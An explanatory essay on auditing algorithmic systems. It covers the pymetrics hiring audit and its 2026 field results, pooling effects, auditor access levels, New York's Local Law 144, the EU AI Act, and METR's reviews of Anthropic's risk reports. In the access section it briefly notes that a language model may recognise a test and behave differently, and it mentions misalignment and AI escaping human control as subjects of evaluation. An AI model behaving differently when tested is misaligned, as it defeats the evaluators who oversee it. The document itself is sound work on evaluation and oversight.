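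A partial remedy is to let some rejected cases through at random. Suppose the employer also interviews a random 75 of the 750 rejected candidates and finds that 5 are suitable. That suggests about 50 suitable people among the 750, and a true positive rate of 150 / (150 + 50) = 75%. Because the sample is small, the Wilson interval for the share of suitable people among the rejected runs from about 3% to 15%, which puts the true positive rate between 58% and 87%. The interviewers shouldn't know which candidates came from the random sample, because they may judge those candidates more harshly.

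The employer could learn more from the same number of interviews by interviewing one in five of the applicants just below the threshold and one in fifty of those far below it. Each person interviewed from the first group then counts as five in the calculation, and each from the second as fifty. This makes the estimate more precise near the threshold, where a small change to the tool would alter decisions, but less precise further down.

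Other remedies use information that already exists. A bank may be able to see whether somebody it rejected repaid a loan from another lender, although the terms may have been different. If applications are assigned to loan officers by rota, a lenient officer will accept some people whom a strict officer would have refused, and their repayment records show how such borrowers do. Neither method provides data on people whom everybody rejects.

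In a welfare system, the missing cases are the applications that nobody investigated. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), an advisory report on profiling welfare recipients for re-examination, recommends adding a random sample to the people the profile selects, so that the system doesn't keep confirming its own earlier choices. The drawback is that investigators examine some people they have no reason to suspect. A city could limit the burden by checking these people's paperwork first and visiting them only if it raises questions.

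## A hiring system that passed its checks, and its results in use

Unlike Smart Check, the hiring models of pymetrics, an American start-up founded in 2013, reached routine use. They passed the company's own fairness tests, which university researchers audited in 2020. Large employers used the models on millions of applications, and in 2026 a second team of researchers published the results. Few products have evidence from both pre-release checks and routine use. Here the two seem to conflict, because with real applicants, models for dozens of jobs failed the kind of test they should have passed before release.

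### How pymetrics built a model

Applicants did not send pymetrics a CV. They played twelve short online games based on psychology experiments, including one in which they pop balloons and so reveal their appetite for risk. Nobody wins or loses these games. The code that the auditors examined turned each person's play into 64 numbers. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how the company used those numbers to build a model for a client's job. It needed three groups of players:

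- **Current employees**: 50 to 100 people who already did the job well, by the employer's own measures, played the games.
- **A comparison group**: pymetrics drew these players from its database to resemble the people who might apply.
- **A test group**: more than 10,000 past players had stated their race and sex. The company balanced this group so that each racial group and each sex had an equal share, and kept it out of training.

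A data scientist then trained a model to distinguish the employees from the comparison group, so an applicant's score measured how closely their play resembled that of the employer's good performers. Applicants in the top 30% were usually "highly recommended", the next 20% "recommended" and the rest "not recommended", but clients could change these cutoffs.

The software searched for a combination of game features that predicted well and produced small differences between groups. It then calculated the lowest impact ratio in the test group at both limits, the 50th and the 70th percentile. If no model reached 0.8, the four-fifths rule's minimum, pymetrics released none, and its staff could ask the employer to reconsider which employees it counted as good. The company said it also re-tested models every year on actual applicants and replaced any that failed.

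### The audit of 2020

In the summer of 2020, a team from Northeastern University checked whether the company did what it claimed before releasing a model. They read its source code and internal manuals and watched a data scientist build and release a model. They also received eight notebooks, which are files that combine code with a record of the work. One was a blank template and seven came from completed projects, but only one of the seven included the data. The auditors had five questions:

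| Question | How they checked | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly to two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups? | Read the code | Yes |
| Do the models use race or sex as an input? | Read the code and inspected the data | No, and they use no obvious proxies such as postcodes |
| Can distorted training data get a biased model past the test? | Tried it with invented data | None of the attempts worked |
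| Can a careless or dishonest employee release a biased model? | Reviewed the release procedure | The software allows it, but the manual checks make it unlikely |
| Do assumptions in preparing the data distort the test? | Compared ways of filling in missing values | Not enough to change the verdict |

For the third question, the auditors imagined a client who wanted a biased model and could supply any employee data. Such a client might submit data only from white men, or have one person play the games 50 times and present the results as those of 50 employees. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues report in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that the software either couldn't find a model that passed the fairness test and stopped, or found one that passed despite the skewed data. The auditors counted both outcomes as failed attacks because every path through the code led to the test.

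On the fourth question, the auditors found that the software did not prevent a data scientist from skipping the test and uploading a model anyway. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions, in which the data scientist had to copy out the pass rates for each group and explain in writing any departure from the usual method. A second data scientist reviewed the checklist and the notebook before release. The auditors judged this reasonable protection because fraud would require two people. They did not measure how often reviewers caught mistakes.

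The fifth question concerned missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. Black players had more gaps than others, and groups often differed in how they played, so the median could misrepresent them. The auditors took the 8,120 players with complete records, deleted some of their values, and compared seven methods of restoring them, of which the median did worst. But when they repeated the fairness test with data from the better methods, the lowest impact ratio stayed above 0.8 at every threshold up to the 80th percentile. This is good evidence about the one model for which the auditors had data, but they warn that their comparison of methods may not hold for others.

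#### What the auditors left out, and who paid

The contract between the university and pymetrics fixed the scope in advance. Wilson and colleagues list what they did not examine, including:

- whether the four-fifths rule and the impact ratio were the right measures of fairness;
- combined groups, such as Black women;
- whether the games measure people's abilities, and whether those abilities matter for the job;
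- how accurately the models predict;
- the yearly re-tests on real applicants;
- newer games and other products, privacy, and security against break-ins.

Pymetrics had wanted to look at combined groups, but it and the auditors left them out because meeting a standard that regulators didn't set might have required the company to choose a less accurate model. That choice could have exposed it to a lawsuit. The auditors, who are computer scientists, considered themselves unqualified to judge the games. They also made no claim about models that pymetrics had customised for a client.

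Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, in instalments over the summer. The auditors received all the money before they delivered their findings, and no payment depended on the result. They had considered working for free, but thought this would set a standard that only well-funded auditors could meet and would exploit graduate students. They published the contract and the budget, kept their tests secret from the company until they had finished, and retained the right to publish negative findings after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix a problem. Four of the later paper's eight authors are pymetrics employees, and the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

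### Four years of applications

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4,197,168 applications from December 2018 to December 2022. About 3.4 million people had applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company supplied the data voluntarily. It could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it could not veto the findings.

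Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, well above the minimum. The researchers then tested each position separately and counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Positions tested | Adverse impact | After correction for repeated tests |
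|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |

The 10.6% is 82 of the 772 positions tested for Black applicants. Lichtenberg (2026), in the Fortune report *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, calls it a share of the jobs in the dataset. But the researchers could not test the other 974 positions for this group because they required at least 30 applicants who had stated their race.

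The affected positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.9% of all the applications that Black applicants sent. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives 26% as a share of people, but in the paper it is a share of applications. The paper found that 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. These figures probably leave out some smaller jobs where the gap was just as wide but not statistically significant.

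Race was missing for 59.8% of applicants, partly because some employers did not let pymetrics collect it. Bommasani and colleagues did not infer it from other details. They expect their totals to be too low because they could not count affected people who hadn't stated their race, and could not test positions where too few applicants had stated it. That argument is fair for the number of people affected, but the ratios could be too high or too low if applicants who stated their race scored differently from those who didn't.

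The researchers also looked at the combined groups that the audit had left out. They found adverse impact on Black women in 56 positions, which received 43.8% of Black women's applications. The share for Black applicants as a whole was 25.9%, but part of the difference comes from the method. Each group is compared with the group that has the best rate, and that rate is more likely to be high by chance when the groups are smaller and more numerous.

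These findings don't identify what caused the disparities. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says so in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, as does Dan Jurafsky, another of the researchers, in Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026). Bana guesses that some ways of playing the games act as proxies for race, and suspects that the employees who served as examples were not a diverse group. The researchers also had no measure of who would have done the jobs well, so they can't tell whether an employer could defend the disparities as job-related.

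### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose that a vendor screens for two jobs, with 100 applicants from each group for each job:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 |
| Job Y | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.63 |
| Both jobs | 130 of 200 (65%) | 130 of 200 (65%) | 1.00 |

Hiring for each job fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, and both differences are far too large to be due to chance. The total shows perfect equality because the gaps run in opposite directions. If X is a job in finance and Y a job in a warehouse, the opposite gap in Y does not help an applicant rejected for X.

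Bana told Smith that the real data looked roughly like this. The published counts suggest that dilution mattered more than cancelling out, since only 4 positions showed adverse impact on white applicants. In the 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, 11,513 more of Black applicants' 39,986 applications would have succeeded if their success rate had matched that of each position's most successful group, a shortfall of 29 percentage points. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants, so the shortfall across all their applications was about 7 points, which is more than the pooled gap of 5.8 points between Black and white applicants.

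Bommasani and colleagues grouped the positions by occupation, but this did little to reveal adverse impact in individual positions. The average ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, for Black and Asian applicants. In computing and mathematics, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, although 8 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact after correction.

Pooling results across jobs can also create a disparity that exists in no single job. Suppose job X accepts 80% of its applicants from each group, job Y accepts 20%, and each group has 100 applicants. If 80 people in group A apply to X and 20 to Y, while 20 in group B apply to X and 80 to Y, the two jobs together accept 68 people from A and 32 from B. B's overall acceptance rate is then 0.47 times A's.

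Testing one position at a time avoids both errors but leaves small samples, so more than half of the positions dropped out of the test for Black applicants. For positions with few applicants, an assessor can calculate the gap within each position and then combine the gaps. This would reveal a consistent disadvantage across many such positions, though gaps in opposite directions would still cancel out.

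### Why models that passed could fail in use

An earlier paper by pymetrics staff reported pooled results, which explains why the company's published figures looked better than those of Bommasani and colleagues. Pooling does not explain the conflict with the audit, because Wilson and colleagues checked a test that pymetrics applied to one model at a time, not pooled results from live use. The company's written procedure said to repeat the calculation for every combination of position and location. Bommasani and colleagues nonetheless link to the audit on their project website as an example of research that studied the vendor's data as a whole.

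Therefore, either something changed between the test group and the real applicants, or some models never went through the standard test. Neither paper shows which. The table separates what the sources establish from inferences.

| Possible explanation | What the sources establish | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| The test group was unlike the applicants | The auditors could not check the resemblance directly | Probably important |
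| Different thresholds | Pymetrics tested at the 50th and 70th percentiles; the later study used a score of 0.5 | Probably explains little |
| Customised models | Clients could change the features, the groups or the fairness test itself | Could explain some failures, but nobody has published how many |
| Sampling error | 82 positions remained after correction | Could explain a few |
| Different dates | The audit describes the summer of 2020; the applications span four years | Could explain some failures |

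#### The test group

A model's impact ratio depends on the people it scores. Suppose a model favours cautious players, and half of the white players and half of the Black players in the test group are cautious. The ratio is then 1. If 60% of the white applicants and 42% of the Black applicants for a real job are cautious, the same model has a ratio of 0.7 for that job. Such a difference could arise from where the employer advertises or which universities its recruiters visit.

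Wilson and colleagues raised this problem themselves. The test group contained only people who had applied to earlier clients and agreed to state their race and sex. Pymetrics matched it to a job by language, device type and sometimes region. The auditors found it somewhat reassuring that, according to company figures, players came from 191 countries and many occupations. But a varied group can still differ from the people who apply for a particular job.

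There is some indirect evidence that the applicants differed from the company's reference population. Bommasani and colleagues describe the scores as percentiles, so a cut-off of 0.5 should pass about half of any group that resembles that population. On average, 58.2% of applicants for a position passed. This doesn't show that the difference varied by race.

Bana guesses that a model may have come to favour one group because of proxies in the games or a lack of diversity among the employees. The test before release was meant to catch such a model, so if one reached employers, the test must also have missed the problem or been run on the wrong people.

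#### Thresholds, customised models and chance

The 0.5 cut-off follows pymetrics' recommendation to the researchers, and it seems to match the lower of the two limits in the company's own test. A difference in thresholds is therefore unlikely to explain the failures. However, some clients divided the scores into three or five bands, and an employer who interviewed only the top band may have had a larger or smaller disparity than the study reports.

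Customised models are harder to assess. One of the seven completed notebooks in the audit contained heavy changes for a client, but pymetrics had included that project on purpose, so the proportion can't be used to estimate how common such changes were. Many positions may also have been outside the United States. Only about a third of the applicants whose country is known lived in the United States, and clients elsewhere had less reason to insist on an American rule.

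Chance alone cannot explain the main result. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the positive findings, or about 4 of the 82. The actual number of false alarms may be somewhat higher because they compared each group with whichever group had done best.

Luck could also have affected the company's own test. The software used the same test group to guide its search for a fair model and to decide whether the model passed, so the chosen model's result will be a little too good. If 10,000 people divide evenly into five racial groups, a ratio near 0.85 has a margin of error of about 0.05. Some models that seemed to pass narrowly may therefore have been just below 0.8, but these effects are too small to explain an average shortfall of 29 points.

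Someone with the models and both sets of data could test the leading explanation by running the models for the 82 positions on their original test groups at the same threshold. If the models passed on those groups but failed on the applicants, the choice of test group would be the main fault. If they failed on both, pymetrics either released them despite the rule or had agreed to a different rule.

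### Whether the audit was wrong

The later study does not contradict the audit's findings on its five questions. Bommasani and colleagues did not examine the code, the training inputs, the attempted attacks or the checklist. Their results could occur even if the software calculates the impact ratio correctly and the company follows its procedure, because correct code can still test a model on unsuitable people.

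The audit's conclusion is easier to criticise. Wilson and colleagues confirm that the company's process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule", but their evidence shows this only for standard models and only for the test group. An employer could easily read the conclusion as a promise that the rule will hold for the people who apply. Bana told Smith that buyers tend to take an audit at face value.

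Wilson and colleagues relied on the yearly re-tests to catch models that did worse on real applicants than on the test group. The audit didn't cover those re-tests, so no outsider had checked the safeguard that mattered most once a model was in use. The 2026 figures don't show that the re-tests failed. The researchers analysed each position's applications together, so a model that pymetrics withdrew after a bad result would still count among the 82.

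### The same people, rejected everywhere

Testing each model separately, even perfectly, would not have revealed the study's other main finding, which concerns people who applied to more than one employer. Because pymetrics stored each person's results for 330 days, someone who applied to several of its clients within that time got several scores from one session of games. In a few cases the same model produced those scores, since 42 models served more than one employer.

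Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the four decisions were independent, about 3% of people (0.418⁴) would be rejected every time. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, but that group had only 522 members, so 4% is about 20 people.

Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants whom every company ignored was about what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. But the economists designed their applicants to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, and ten companies might reject a weak one even if each had its own recruiters. Bommasani and colleagues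 accept that they can't separate the effect of these differences from that of a shared vendor.

They also had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants. All 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so no one was rejected by every model. But people had to apply to 25 models that screened for related jobs to bring their risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

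### The vendor's response and a later audit

Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, according to Lichtenberg. The data agreement also allowed the company to respond to negative findings by starting repairs and having them described in the publication, but the paper describes none.

Harver had already published a newer audit of the same product, done for New York City's law on hiring tools. Harver's *Understanding Your Assessment* contains the July 2025 report, in which the auditing firm BABL AI passed the product in every category. Harver ran the tests itself on applications from 2024, and BABL AI checked the tests. Black applicants had the highest selection rate of the main groups, at 59.0%, compared with 57.1% for white and 53.9% for Asian applicants.

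That is a clear change from the pooled rates for 2018 to 2022, when Black applicants had the lowest rate. The models may have improved, or Black applicants may have applied more often for jobs with high selection rates. The published figures don't show which, because they combine all the models in one table. They also leave out 317,513 people of unknown race, two-thirds of the total. Harver concludes in its introduction that its assessments are fair, but BABL AI states that it did not certify the product as free of bias. Harver would have to publish the results for each position to show whether the disparities in particular jobs have gone.

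## What the assessor can see and who sets the pass mark

Neither research team examined both pymetrics' code and its results from real applicants, so neither could explain why models that passed before release failed in use. An assessor's findings depend on what the client lets them see and on who chose the standard, often the organisation being assessed.

### What each level of access can show

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe four kinds of access:

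- **Black-box**: the auditor submits inputs and sees the outputs.
- **Grey-box**: the auditor also gets some internal information, such as the probability that a language model assigns to each possible next word.
- **White-box**: the auditor has the whole model, including its parameters, and can train it further.
- **Outside-the-box**: the auditor gets background material such as code, documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

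More of one kind of access does not make up for the lack of another. An assessor can't tell from the parameters which data trained the model, and one who has every document but can't run the system can't measure its error rate. The table applies this to a hiring tool, separating code from data and adding conversations with staff.

| What the assessor can see | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
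|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Does changing the name on a CV change the decision? | Did the model or a later filter cause the change? |
| Source code | Does every model go through the fairness test before release? | What did the model learn from past applications? |
| Parameters | Which details of a CV move the score most? | Who decided which past applicants counted as successful? |
| Training data | How many of the "successful" examples are women? | Why did the team choose this target? |
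| Staff | Do recruiters overrule the tool, and why? | How often is the tool wrong? |

The main weakness of testing outputs is that nobody can try every input. Suppose a hiring model has learned to mark down graduates of one small university, which appears on one CV in 5,000. A test with 2,000 random CVs has only a 33% chance of including one such graduate, and a single low score wouldn't stand out. An assessor with access to the model's parameters can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would change the score, and use this to search for details with an unusually large effect. They can also train a language model further to see whether it has harmful abilities that it doesn't normally show.

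Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test cases can correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the fault. Outputs also don't show which part of a product produced them. In the coding test of Fable 5.1, for example, an older model answered most of the requests.

Their paper shows which techniques each kind of access allows. It doesn't compare audits of the same system under different kinds of access, so it doesn't establish how many more faults an assessor with wider access would find. Karvonen and Marks's hiring study suggests that this number varies. They detected the bias from the models' outputs alone and needed the internals only to repair it.

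*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that assessors should at least have access to a system's outputs. Querying a system gives direct evidence about it, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than handing over the model. The paper also argues that the results are bound to match the system's behaviour in practice. That last claim is reasonable for a model that scores CVs, but not for a language model that may recognise a test and behave differently.

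Outsiders often have only a model card to work from. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and those on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often. Evaluation and limitations are among the subjects that matter most to an assessor.

Up to the start of 2024, outside audits of the leading models relied mainly on queries and a few documents, according to Casper and colleagues. Some developers now offer much more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, would get access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and the safety lab Apollo Research. Depending on the evaluation,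 the assessors may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. No law required either company to grant this access, and each agreement covers only what the company accepted.

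### Security, privacy and trade secrets

A developer has good reasons to limit access. Someone who copies a model's parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards. Training data may contain personal details, and a competitor could learn from the methods. Giving outsiders this material also creates another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill in credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case.

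Much of this risk comes from copying the model, and an assessor can do most of an assessment without a copy. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model while the parameters stay with the developer. They say this allows every test that full access allows. The auditor could also work in a secure room on the developer's premises, under a nondisclosure contract. Amsterdam had a similar arrangement with the journalists who examined Smart Check, but the journalists had to trust city staff to run the tests correctly.

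Trade secrets are harder to protect this way, because the assessor has to learn something to judge it and may then want to publish the evidence. Companies also have an interest in overstating this difficulty. While lobbying on the European Union's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code. That may be true of accuracy, but the auditors of pymetrics had to read the code to learn that every model went through the fairness test.

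### Why results and process both need checking

Suppose a tool recommends everyone who scores 60 or more, which is 50% of men and 35% of women, so the impact ratio is 0.70. The employer then lowers the cut-off to 55 for women only, so that 45% of them pass and the ratio rises to 0.90. An auditor who receives only the selection rates will find nothing wrong, although the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids both adjusting scores by sex and using separate cut-offs for men and women.

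An auditor who can submit CVs might catch this by sending the same CV under a man's name and a woman's. A CV that scores 57 would pass with the woman's name and fail with the man's. But if a recruiter makes the change in a spreadsheet after the tool has finished, the auditor will have to look at the records or ask the recruiter to find it. "Access to outputs" can mean choosing the inputs or only receiving past results, so an audit report should state which the auditor had.

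A sound process can also produce a bad result, as Amsterdam found in its pilot, and a developer can offer poor evidence for a correct conclusion. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a staff survey. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and experience since the model's release supported it. Someone who checked only the conclusion would have approved a method that might fail on the next model.

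### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the best test so far of a legally required quantitative check. It requires a yearly bias audit of hiring and promotion tools, and the employer must publish the results. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

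The median can be a poor guide to what happens to applicants. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread, and group B's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 55% of group A and 45% of group B score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, it selects about 12.2% of A and 7.8% of B, and the ratio falls to 0.64, though the published audit would still show 0.82.

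The law also sets no pass mark. An employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software for these audits at the auditing firm Eticas. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), describes the required tests as a minimum and lists the choice of metrics and the reliability of the data among the law's open problems.

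#### Who decides whether the law applies

Under New York City's Local Law 144, the employer in effect decides whether its hiring tool is covered. The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, which the city defines as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could rent the same model and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. The duty to audit also falls on employers, although most of them rent their tools from vendors who hold the code and the training data.

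For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports for 18 employers (5%) and the required notice telling applicants about the tool for 13 (3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 published audits in the first six months.

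These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. Some may also have emailed their notices or put their audits where nobody could find them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. A central register of audits would at least make the count of compliant employers reliable, but the city doesn't keep one.

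Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that balanced, but employers with bad results also had a reason not to publish, since doing so could invite a lawsuit. Suppose 40 employers commission audits and 30 get good results. If 16 of those 30 publish, but only one of the ten with bad results does, then 16 of the 17 published audits (94%) are good, compared with 75% of all the audits. The fines may not be enough to make employers with bad results publish. They run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation could cost at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost far more.

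#### How the city enforced it

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints to enforce the law. Complaints are a weak basis for enforcement because applicants who receive no notice rarely know that a tool assessed them. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the department's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Only 3 of the 12 test calls by the state's auditors reached the right place, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's article. The department had looked at 32 employers and flagged one possible problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits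 Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the department's records were incomplete and its reviews of bias audits inadequate. The department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

The count of 17 matters beyond New York because the department and the state's auditors looked at the same employers under the same law and reached very different results. Even a rule with a precise formula depends on somebody competent reading the reports. Better enforcement would not remove the employer's power to decide that the law doesn't apply, because the law's definition gives the employer that power.

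### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act classes hiring tools and several other uses of AI as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must have procedures for examining and testing it before, during and after development. It must also test the system before putting it on the market, using measures and thresholds that it has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. This goes much further than Local Law 144, which requires one calculation a year and doesn't cover accuracy.

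The Act leaves the provider to choose the measures and thresholds, though technical standards may narrow the choice. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider also judges whether it has met the requirements, without an outside auditor. A provider could set a low pass mark, meet it and document everything properly. The authorities can challenge that pass mark, but only if they examine the assessment.

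Nobody yet knows how well this works. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for hiring and the other uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The table compares these rules with a threshold Anthropic set for itself as an early warning that AI is speeding up the company's research.

| Standard | Who chooses the measure | Who sets the pass mark | Who judges the result first |
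|---|---|---|---|
| US four-fifths rule | Federal agencies | Federal agencies | The employer |
| Local Law 144 | New York City | Nobody | An auditor whom the employer hires |
| EU AI Act, hiring tools | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| Anthropic's early warning | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with a published review by METR |

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers a report from August. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

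METR had much more information than the public did. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and held around fifteen interviews. Its staff could read a private version of the risk report and see benchmark scores for unreleased models. Brinsa writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

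Anthropic was less certain in its private report than in its public one. Publicly, it reported that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that the company's private central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate but hid how close the estimate was to the limit, which only someone with both versions could have noticed.

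On the same day, METR published a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Anthropic could remove confidential information from both publications, and in the companion study it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers move faster.

| Subject | What METR saw | What readers got |
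|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Results that included unreleased models | A rate of improvement 1.9 times the earlier one, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Progress in training methods | Anthropic's estimates | A note that Anthropic had withheld them |
| Bottlenecks and forecasts | Details of both | A note that Anthropic had withheld the details |
| Computing power for safety and for capabilities | Nothing conclusive, because Anthropic dropped the planned check midway | A note that this had happened |

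METR concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. Readers can't reconstruct that judgement from the published data, because other reasonable choices in the analysis give benchmark estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. METR relied partly on the hidden evidence to choose within that range, and acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgement more than they should. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

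A report without redactions isn't necessarily more reliable. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, covers another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. However, the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report, so there was less to remove. The November assessors saw far more, and their more detailed findings are harder for anyone else to verify.

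### Internal and external assessors

A company's own staff can examine a design before anyone builds it, know where the records are and can fix the problems they find. Even an outside assessor with good access depends on them. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 for a preliminary assessment before its release, but it relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks. METR would have had little chance of finding a mistake by the company in those scores.

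Outsiders have less to lose from bad news, but this depends on who pays them and who can dismiss them. Local Law 144 requires an auditor with no financial stake in the outcome, yet the employer chooses and hires the auditor. Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the November work, though it used free computing credits. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

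SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't a meaningful check because it has too few staff, shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and has no powers that Anthropic couldn't take away. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, but banks, unlike Anthropic, can't remove their supervisors.

METR's record weakens this criticism. It disagreed with Anthropic in public about the threshold, rejected the evidence in the February report and objected to the redactions. These cases show that it can criticise the company, but not how often it holds back. METR notes that complaining about redactions could affect its future access. A government assessor with a legal right of entry wouldn't face that risk, although New York's experience suggests that legal authority is of little use without trained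 staff.

Internal teams should do the early and repeated checks, since nobody else is there at the time. Outside assessors add most to the decision about whether a system is good enough to release or keep using, where the company's interest is strongest.

### Proposed remedies and the evidence for them

Fixed criteria would let two auditors examine the same system and report comparable results. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) borrows this idea from financial auditing and derives a set of criteria from New York's Local Law 144. The law shows that fixed criteria can produce comparable figures, but that they also need a pass mark, a clear rule on who is covered and someone to check the reports.

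It may be too early to set fixed criteria for the most capable models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standard claims which an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public so that other researchers can develop the methods. That proposal is hard to reconcile with the redactions in METR's report. A partial answer is to fix the criteria where the measurement is well understood, as with error rates in hiring, and to publish the reasoning in other cases.

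Accreditation would require auditors to prove their competence and independence before signing a report. It could keep out firms that sell easy passes, but it wouldn't help an auditor who can't see the data. No study cited here has tested whether accredited auditors find more faults. An accrediting body could collect that evidence by giving several firms the same system with known faults, counting how many each firm finds and measuring how well their verdicts agree.

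**Published scope** is the easiest of the three to provide. The auditor states what they examined, what access they had, who paid and what they left out. Casper and colleagues consider this necessary for interpreting any audit. It is most clearly useful in the pymetrics case, where the published list of exclusions shows readers that the audit never covered the yearly re-tests. METR's table of withheld evidence has the same purpose.

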